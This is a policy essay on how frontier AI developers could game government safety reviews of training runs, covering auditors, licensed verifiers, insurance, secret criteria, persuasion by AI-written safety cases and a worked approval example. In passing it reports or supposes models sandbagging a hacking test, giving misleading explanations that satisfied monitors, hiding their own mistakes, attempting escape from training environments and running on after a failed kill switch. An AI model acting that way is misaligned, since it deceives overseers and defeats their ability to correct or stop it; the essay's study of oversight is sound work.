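President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement at the White House on 29 September. National Law Review describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the auditors' reports. The committee is useful because it lets the auditor report problems to people other than the managers who want the model finished. But the agreement does not define independence, set qualifications for auditors, require them to publish anything or impose penalties, so each company can decide what counts as complying.

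The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) might supply some of the missing standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. SAFA would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order on the subject did not get enough support inside the administration.

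The companies' model is FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA, and most brokers cannot legally do business with the public without joining it. A purely private SAFA would have no such supervisor and no power to exclude a company from the market. If it certified auditors and let developers choose among them, it would also keep the conflict of interest that Gujarat removed.

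Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller company, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports. Cohere competes with them, so it has an interest in the complaint. Still, an industry body could be both lenient towards its founders and strict with newcomers, for example by requiring expensive tests that only the largest companies can afford.

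### Who funds the evaluators

Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR depends on developers for computing credits and early access to models, as Hatheway points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). She reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. She proposes a network of independent institutes at universities and non-profits, funded by governments and philanthropists.

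Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind and proposed the idea behind SAFA, thinks industry would have to provide most of the money for a testing body because the staff and computing power cost so much. Industry could fund reviews without each developer paying its own reviewer. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law. The legislature could collect audit fees the same way and let the agency assign and pay the auditors, much as Gujarat's experiment did.

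Few figures exist for the size of the whole sector, but the known teams are small. Apollo Research has assigned six people to OpenAI for four months, and six part-time reviewers examined DeepMind's safety case. If an approval regime reviewed 20 training runs a year and spent 40 person-months on each, ten times the effort on DeepMind's case, it would need about 67 full-time reviewers. At the earlier assumption of $25,000 per person-month, they would cost $20m a year, before computing costs. Finding that many qualified people who don't hope to work for a developer would be harder than funding the reviews.

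### The case for licensed private verifiers

Many advocates of outside review want the government to license private verifiers, called independent verification organizations (IVOs), instead of doing the work itself. In the purest version, the state sets the required level of safety, and competing IVOs work out how to test for it. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets a state department approve up to five IVOs.

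The best argument for this model is that legislators and agencies know less about frontier AI than the companies that build it, and that any detailed rule they write may soon be out of date. A private verifier can pay competitive salaries, change its tests in weeks and lose its licence if it does bad work. Fathom, the non-profit that backed SB 813, argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the builder, the tester and the standard-setter should be three separate organisations. Fortune (2026) carried a similar argument for the FRONTIER Act, comparing IVOs with the outsiders who check aircraft, drugs and company accounts.

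IVOs could also test something more useful than an Illinois auditor does. In the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a member of Fathom contrasts auditing whether a company kept its word with an "independent crash test" of the product. A crash test would expose an unsafe product even if its developer had fully followed an undemanding framework. Before a training run starts, though, there is no product to test, so the verifier would have to judge an argument about the planned model.

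The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* accepts much of this reasoning but objects that developers would typically select and pay their IVOs. Competition meant to improve the tests could then make them easier to pass. Research on vehicle testers and rating agencies supports this concern, because both became more lenient, or appeared to, when customers had more alternatives. The Institute wrote that SB 813 had failed, but the governor later signed a weaker version in September. The Institute's criticism of who pays still applies to that version.

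The threat of losing a licence answers the objection only if the licensing agency can tell a lenient verifier from a strict one. The same threat failed in Gujarat because nobody repeated the auditors' measurements. A licensing agency could repeat some of each IVO's tests and assign IVOs to developers at random. Developers would then no longer choose their verifiers, but the system would still use private expertise. With only five verifiers, however, there would be a large gap if one withdrew or lost its licence.

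### Insurers as reviewers

The Institute's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. The insurer then examines the developer to set the price. Unlike an auditor, which keeps its fee even if a safety case fools it, the insurer loses its own money if it judges badly. Suppose a policy pays out $10bn after a catastrophe. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, the insurer needs a premium of at least $100m a year. If the developer's safety case convinces it that the chance is 0.2%, it charges $20m and can expect to lose $80m a year.

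An insurer may also have reason to spend on safety where its customers do not. Another piece from the Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the houses next door. One owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' protection, but an insurer that covers most of the street benefits from the protection of every house it insures. Similarly, an insurer of several AI developers could pay for research into better safety tests that no single developer would fund.

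*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that insurance can be especially effective against catastrophic accidents, where ordinary market pressure is weak. It suggests a mandate that covers catastrophic risks, encourages a specialised insurer or one that developers own jointly, and forbids a developer to insure itself through its own subsidiary. Such a subsidiary would have no more reason to be strict than the developer's own staff. The paper lists an address for its author at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would benefit if more developers needed cover, but states that the company did not fund the research.

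Insurance has serious limits for the worst risks. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil concedes in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that no plausible policy could pay for a million deaths, and that nobody can collect damages after human extinction. In the example above, a catastrophe that did $1tn of damage would cost the insurer only $10bn, so the premium would reflect 1% of the harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability. An insurer has little to lose if courts cannot make the developer pay for the damage it causes.

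Pricing is difficult too. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes insurers excluding AI risks from their policies and lacking data on the frequency and size of losses. An insurer could also undercharge for years without noticing. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year, there is about a 90% chance that none happens in ten years, so a manager who accepts weak safety cases will probably look successful for the whole decade. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop for losses too large for private insurers. That might bring insurers back, but the more of the loss the government bears, the less reason insurers have to be strict.

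CSIS also recommends licensing IVOs, and the two models could be combined. An insurer with billions of dollars at risk could choose and pay the IVO, and would want it to report safety problems. In an approval regime, this would be most useful for moderate accidents that a policy can cover. The regulator would still have to judge the risk of extreme ones.

### Vetting without stated criteria

In mid-2026 the US government began deciding informally which frontier models companies could release. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that an executive order which claimed to create a voluntary testing programme had in practice created compulsory licensing. He says the administration revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's latest model, and then apparently asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6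 to a small group of American companies.

According to Ball, nobody, including the officials who granted permission, knew what a company had to show to get it. He expected the officials to refuse every request until they had a standard, and he doubted they could write a good one soon. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the technical agency responsible for testing, had lost its new head within days of his appointment. Its staff had reportedly been ordered to stop work for much of the crisis.

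Ball has a stake in the issue. His opening disclaimer that nothing in the piece is OpenAI's view suggests a connection with a company that the restrictions hurt, and he had previously proposed a version of licensed private verification. CNA's report of Anthropic's suspension in June and The Standard's description of the order as ruling out mandatory licensing support parts of his account. But his claim that officials had no criteria rests mostly on his own contacts.

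He was too pessimistic in predicting constant refusals. Anthropic's suspension lasted nearly three weeks, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. Neither event shows whether officials had settled on a standard or changed their minds.

Hatheway reports that in May the administration was considering a group of officials and industry executives to design the vetting of models, with intelligence agencies as possible reviewers. She objected that a process designed with the companies under review could not be independent. The testing centre relied on voluntary agreements with developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It could gather evidence about a model, but the agreements did not define how much risk was acceptable.

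Without stated criteria, an honest developer cannot know which tests to run or, after a refusal, what to fix. It has a strong incentive to focus on the officials instead, by finding out whom they trust and what worries them that week. This tailoring leaves no document for anyone to check. Ball argues that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up, so each week of delay makes support from an influential official more valuable.

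Secret tests are harder to game, but reviewers can keep individual tests secret and still publish what a model has to achieve, as American car regulators did after the Volkswagen fraud.

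## Which rules counter which kind of gaming

A rule that stops one kind of gaming can fail to stop another. Repeating a pollution measurement exposes an auditor who made up a reading, but repeating the tests that Boeing reported would not have revealed that it had left out a pilot's slow reaction in a simulator. A regulator choosing rules for training runs needs to know which kind of gaming each rule addresses and how closely the example that supports it resembles AI.

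### How the cases compare

In most of the cases, the applicant knew something that the reviewer did not. BAE Systems knew how many of the Nimrod's hazards were still open, and Volkswagen knew what its software did. Aducanumab is the exception, and it shows that full information does not guarantee a good decision. The FDA had the trial plans and the patient data, but still approved the drug on a measure it chose after seeing the results.

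Approval was also worth more to the applicant than an accurate answer. Biogen hoped for as much as $18bn a year. BAE Systems stood to gain very little, but even a small gain can lead to gaming if the reviewer is unlikely to notice.

Reviewers usually needed something from the applicant as well. Gujarat's auditors wanted next year's contract, Boeing's authorized representatives got their salaries from Boeing, and METR needs developers to give it access to their models.

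The cases differ in ways that affect which rules could have helped:

| Case | What went wrong | Could someone else repeat the measurement? | Track record at the time | Intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nimrod | Hollow analysis, undisclosed open hazards | No, for the chance of a rare fire | 30 years of flights, wrongly reassuring | One deliberate omission amid general complacency |
| Gujarat audits | False readings | Yes, usually within a couple of weeks | Yearly reports on many plants | Often deliberate |
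| 737 MAX | Softened description, omitted test result | Partly, in a simulator | Long for the 737, none for MCAS | Deliberate wording, otherwise unclear |
| Antidepressants | Unpublished or recast trials | Only with new trials | Trials only | Unclear |
| Aducanumab | The reviewer changed the test | Only with a new trial | Trials only | Unclear |
| Volkswagen | Software that recognised the test | Yes, but only on the road | Cars already on sale | Deliberate |
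| DeepMind's safety case | Undefined claim, thin evidence | Yes for test scores, no for the claim about oversight | Short | No clear sign of deceit |

A training run combines difficulties from several of the other cases. A second team can repeat a test on a small model, as in Gujarat, but nobody can measure whether the finished model will cause a catastrophe, as with the chance of the Nimrod fire. Earlier models offer some track record, but OpenAI acknowledges that new complexity emerges at each level of capability, which is one reason it thinks AI safety cases will be hard to make rigorous. A clean record would also take a long time to become reassuring. Even after 20 approved runs without a catastrophe, the chance of one could still be as high as 14% per run, at the 95% confidence level.

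Punishment might have deterred Volkswagen's engineers, who knew they were cheating, but not the officials who graded the Nimrod's fire hazard and apparently believed their own grade. The most useful rules work whether or not the gaming is deliberate.

### Eight rules and the evidence for them

The table rates how well each rule would counter each form of gaming. These ratings are judgements drawn from the cases. The evidence is experimental if someone assigned the rule at random, and observational if people have watched the rule, or something close to it, in real cases. If nobody has measured gaming with the rule in force, the evidence is argued only.

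| Rule | Tailoring | Selective evidence | Paper compliance | Evidence | A way round the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers paid from a pool | Some | Little | Strong | Experimental, as part of the Gujarat package | Hint at future jobs |
| Back-checks | Little | Little | Strong | Experimental, in the same package | Report only tests that repeat well |
| Pre-registered tests | Some | Strong | Little | Observational, from drug trials | Try each test in private first |
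| Reviewer-run tests | Some | Strong | Some | Observational, from Volkswagen | Train the model on similar tests |
| Funded counter-cases | Strong | Some | Strong | Argued only, after one trial on an AI safety case | Bury the critics in documents |
| Liability for false statements | Little | Some | Some | Observational, mostly of failures | Keep every sentence vague but true |
| Publication | Some | Some | Some | Observational, from isolated examples | Call damaging details secret |
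| Protected dissent | Some | Strong | Some | Argued only | Let few employees see the whole picture |

The best evidence concerns false measurements, which may be the easiest kind of gaming to catch, and it supports a reform that governments rarely adopt. When Duflo and colleagues published their results in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors. In 2002, Congress created an oversight body for auditors but did not require companies to change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission had supported such a rule. In 2008, New York's attorney general secured a smaller reform when credit rating agencies agreed to take payment upfront. An agency that has already been paid loses less by giving an unwelcome rating, although the issuer can still go elsewhere next time.

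Liability has done little to deter gaming where detection was unlikely. Gujarat's auditors could lose their certification for false reports, yet false reports were common. Both the Gujarat system and Boeing's regulators detected little before the damage was done, so these failures do not show that penalties are useless. Larger penalties combined with frequent checks might work, but none of the cases tested that combination on a company with as much to gain as a frontier developer.

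Reviewer-run tests need legal backing. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that the institute relies on developers' cooperation. Their cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's. Reviewers could adapt some of the developers' methods. For example, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape its training environment, and a reviewer could set the targets for such an exercise.

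A funded counter-case goes further than the dissent report that OpenAI recommends, because someone outside the company writes it. The three counter-cases in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found serious gaps, but no decision depended on them, so nobody knows whether they would have changed one. Barrett and colleagues tried to show that the system was unsafe, following Leveson, who proposed this approach as a remedy for confirmation bias. They also advise reviewers to assess the remaining risk themselves before reading the developer's estimate.

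Even protections for dissent can exist only on paper. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable, but said the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways. A regulator therefore has to examine both the policy and what happens to employees who complain.

Several rules depend on each other. Pre-registration needs a complete log of tests, and employees can tell whoever reads the log where to look. Buhl and colleagues note that there is little empirical evidence for safety cases, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Even a well-chosen set of rules would therefore protect a method that is largely untested.

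### Resubmitting a refused case

A developer that fails a review will probably try again. Suppose each review has a 10% chance of wrongly accepting an unsafe run. If the developer submits the same unsafe run five times and the reviews are independent, the chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Keeping the overall chance at 10% would require each review to wrongly accept no more than about 2% of unsafe runs.

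An approval is also weaker evidence of safety when it follows a refusal. Suppose half of all runs are safe, and a review passes 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones. A run that passes at the first attempt is 90% likely to be safe. One that fails and then passes, with nothing changed, is only 50% likely to be safe, because the two results cancel out. A second panel that doesn't know about the refusal will trust its own approval far too much.

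A complete ban on resubmission would stop this, but it could also give the developer more reason to game the first review, because a refusal would be final. It would be better to require the developer to show what has changed in the run, its safeguards or the evidence, and to give the new panel the reasons for every earlier refusal. Rewriting only the argument would not count.

Random assignment makes the problem worse if each attempt goes to an entirely new panel, since the developer gets another chance of finding lenient reviewers. Keeping the old panel also has a drawback, because the developer now knows what its members dislike. A regulator could keep one reviewer who remembers the flaw and replace the others. The new members could write their own view of the run before reading the refusal, so that they do not copy it.

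### Learning what reviewers accept

Honest developers also learn from reviewers, and METR's comments on Anthropic's drafts led to improvements. But a developer can also learn which arguments a panel fails to question. Suppose a developer with an unsafe run can choose among four kinds of argument. Three have a 10% chance of success each, and the fourth has a 40% chance because the panel understands it poorly. Learning of this weakness raises the developer's chance of success from 17.5%, if it had picked at random, to 40%.

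Changing the panel slows this learning, but not by much when reviewers are scarce. If a regulator draws three reviewers at random from a pool of six, each has a 50% chance of serving on any given review, so after five reviews the developer has a 97% chance of having met any particular reviewer. A counter-case helps even when the developer knows the panel, because its writers can point out the weakness the developer is exploiting.

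### Published and secret criteria

Published criteria help honest developers know what to build, and they let outsiders check whether the reviewer applied the same standard to everyone. They also make gaming easier. For example, a developer could train a model to fail a known hacking test, or split one large training run into several smaller ones to stay under a threshold based on computing power.

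Secret criteria prevent developers from tailoring their safety cases to them, but encourage developers to lobby the officials who know them. The criteria also become less secret each time a reviewer uses them. A developer that sees only "pass" or "fail" learns little from each attempt, but an honest developer needs more detail to fix a real fault. Once a reviewer tells a developer which question the model got wrong, the reviewer can no longer use that question with the same developer.

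American car regulators compromised by publishing the limits and keeping the tests secret. A reviewer who did the same could give full reasons for a refusal and then retire the questions those reasons revealed. This would require a steady supply of new tests, and somebody would have to check that they were as hard as the old ones. Otherwise, a developer that failed once might pass the next time only because the questions were easier.

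### National reviewers and their own companies

A national reviewer may be lenient towards its own country's companies because it wants them to succeed. American regulators exposed the fraud at Volkswagen, a German company, but let the MAX, made by the American company Boeing, keep flying after the first crash. The two cases involved different agencies and very different facts, so the contrast only suggests what favouritism might look like.

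Safety cases are vulnerable to political pressure because approval rests on judgement. An official who wants a refusal reversed can ask the reviewer to reconsider in the national interest, and the reviewer can accept a weak argument without breaking any written rule. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's news summary, reports that President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" at the United Nations in September. Reviewers who answer to a government with that view might struggle to refuse a leading American developer.

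Britain has less reason to favour a frontier developer, since companies based in the United States and China produce most of the leading models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says this puts those developers outside Britain's legal reach. It also hopes Britain will become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems. That could create the same conflict of interest seen in Gujarat, because a country that earns money by reviewing foreign companies has a reason to keep them as customers.

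If countries agreed to recognise each other's approvals, developers would not have to repeat the process, but they could apply wherever they expected the most lenient review. If approval from any one of three countries were enough, and each independently accepted 10% of unsafe runs, the chance that at least one would accept a given unsafe run would be 27%. Putting a foreign reviewer on each panel would make favouritism harder, but it would also expose secrets to another government, which might want the run to fail. The committee is collecting evidence on a possible global convention on AI safety in 2027, but has not settled how such reviews would work.

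### Safety cases written with AI

Anthropic said that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code it merged by May 2026 (Business Standard, *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules*). Developers will probably use AI to write safety cases too, and AI can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared it with skilled people in four experiments with 6,923 participants.

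In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated it again. Some of the human persuaders were elite debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The AI still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

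The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from how much it writes. It averaged 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The limits also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12.

Across 13 groups of conversations, those with more claims changed opinions more. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims, and participants barely noticed when a larger share of the claims was false. The researchers limited length and speed together and did not vary the number of claims separately, so they cannot say exactly which of these made the difference.

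If reviewers react in the same way, a developer could gain by producing claims faster than anyone can check them. A page limit, in the spirit of Haddon-Cave's short Risk Case, would help, and so would requiring evidence for every important claim.

The study did not test whether AI can persuade safety reviewers. Its participants were members of the public in online chats that typically lasted about 14 minutes, not specialists studying a technical document for weeks. They had no duty to look for faults, and nobody in the conversation argued the other side. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for those who knew less), but this is only weak evidence of how experts might respond. The effect faded from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, which may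 not help a reviewer who has to decide within weeks.

Questions and answers during a review would resemble the experiment more closely than a written safety case does. In one review, METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. If an AI drafted the replies, METR would be dealing with the same kind of fast, fluent partner as the participants did. A regulator could require short answers from a named employee and sometimes ask that person to explain the argument without help.

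Experts can sometimes spot weak reasoning in well-written text. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), AI models wrote legal judgments for a Polish qualifying exam. The examining committee praised their style but found the analysis limited, and the models sometimes cited laws that do not exist. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, which would remove an easy warning sign for reviewers.

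A developer preparing its next training run would probably use its best existing model to draft the safety case. If that model had goals its developer did not intend, the safety case could be slanted even if everyone at the company was honest. Business Standard, citing Axios, reports claims by unnamed sources that some advanced internal models have produced misleading explanations that satisfied the people monitoring them. Reviewers can use AI from a different developer to trace claims and look for contradictions, but people still have to check the AI's work, as the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found.

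### What the rules cost

Delay is probably the largest burden on an honest developer, and each extra check adds to it. Checks also stop some safe runs by mistake. If a run must pass four independent checks, and each wrongly fails 5% of safe runs, about 19% of safe runs will fail at least one. Regulators can reduce these mistakes by letting a developer respond to a failed check before the final decision.

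Fixed costs hurt small developers most. A $10m review adds 1% to the cost of a $1bn training run but 20% to the cost of a $50m one. Large companies might therefore welcome strict rules that keep competitors out. Fladgate reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar point when Anthropic's chief executive asked for a limited exemption from competition law so that developers could agree on safety standards. Ferguson warned that asking for exemptions while lobbying for new regulations could look like "moat digging". Charging for reviews in proportion to a developer's revenue or the size of the run would reduce the disadvantage to small developers.

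Reviews also put secrets at risk. Reviewers and counter-case writers need to know how a model works, and rivals could learn what a developer is planning from a public register of tests. If 30 outsiders have access and each has a 1% chance of leaking in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 26%. A regulator can keep the register private until after the decision and let reviewers read the most sensitive documents only on the developer's premises, but both measures make it harder for others to check the review.

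Good reviewers are also scarce. Elon Musk has proposed that competing laboratories test each other's models before release, which would provide more of them. Their staff have the right skills and would be happy to find a rival's mistakes. But a rival could exaggerate a flaw to delay a competitor, or ignore one in the hope of similar treatment later. Because there are only a few leading developers, each would soon review a company that had recently reviewed it. Rivals would be more useful writing counter-cases than judging safety cases, because an independent panel could then test their objections.

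Honest developers are at a further disadvantage if they admit doubts and dishonest ones do not. Reviewers should therefore treat a weakness that the developer discloses less severely than one they have to discover. Barrett and colleagues recommend asking the developer which parts of its argument are weakest. Even an incomplete answer is useful, because reviewers have reason to look harder when a developer names only trivial weaknesses.

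### One application from registration to decision

An invented example shows how the rules could work together. A developer wants to train a model with five times the computing power of its last one. Before collecting evidence, it registers 40 tests of smaller models. For each test, it states the conditions, the number of attempts and the result that would count against the training run. In one test, a model has to report its own mistakes, and the developer agrees that the model fails if it hides more than 5% of them. From then on, the company's computers record every test in a log that staff cannot edit.

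The regulator draws three reviewers from a pool of 12, excluding anyone who has recently worked for the developer. It pays them from a levy on all developers and hires two more people to write a counter-case. The reviewers list the ways they think the run could cause harm before they open the developer's submission. The developer limits its safety case to 60 pages and identifies the weakest steps in it. A senior executive signs a statement that the safety case leaves out no relevant result.

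The reviewers repeat eight randomly chosen tests from the 40 registered. If the developer had faked five results, the reviewers would have a 69% chance of picking at least one of them. They also run five tests that the developer has never seen. All the repeated results match the developer's, and the model passes the new tests.

But the log contains 43 tests, three of which the safety case omits. In one of those three, a small model hid 12% of its mistakes. The team says the software had a bug, so it fixed the bug and reran the test. An engineer, whom the law protects from retaliation, tells the reviewers that nobody looked for the same bug in the tests that went well. This looks more like confirmation bias than fraud, but it means the 40 results in the safety case may be wrong too.

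The counter-case raises doubt about whether the developer could stop the run in an emergency. The doubt is realistic, because Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September and a model kept running for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand. The reviewers order a drill, in which the developer takes 20 minutes to stop the run instead of the one minute it had promised.

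After ten weeks the panel refuses the application and publishes its reasons, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The developer must check every test for the bug and repair the off switch before reapplying. The regulator separately considers whether the executive's statement was reasonable, since an unreasonable one could lead to a fine even if she believed it.

The developer returns eight weeks later. The model now hides 3% of its mistakes, the corrected results of the other tests still meet their registered limits, and the off switch works in 40 seconds. One of the original reviewers and two new ones examine the changes for four weeks and approve the run. The developer has to pause at four set points to repeat the main tests. Approval lapses if a result crosses its limit or the developer makes a major design change.

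The two reviews take about 14 person-months, which would cost roughly $360,000 at the earlier assumption of $25,000 per person-month. The 22 weeks between the first submission and approval would cost the developer far more, $110m if each week of delay costs $5m, but it spent eight of those weeks repairing faults that it should have found itself.

The combined rules also make punishment more credible. In the original example, only a fine above $1bn would deter gaming. Suppose the new rules cut what gaming adds to the chance of approval from 20 percentage points to five, and the chance of catching faked results is 69%. A fine of about $36m would then be enough, though that is still far above the caps in the American state laws. The 69% applies only to results that the developer reported. If the developer ran its early trials on rented computers outside the log, repeating the registered tests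 would not reveal them, and the reviewers would have to rely on an employee to speak up.
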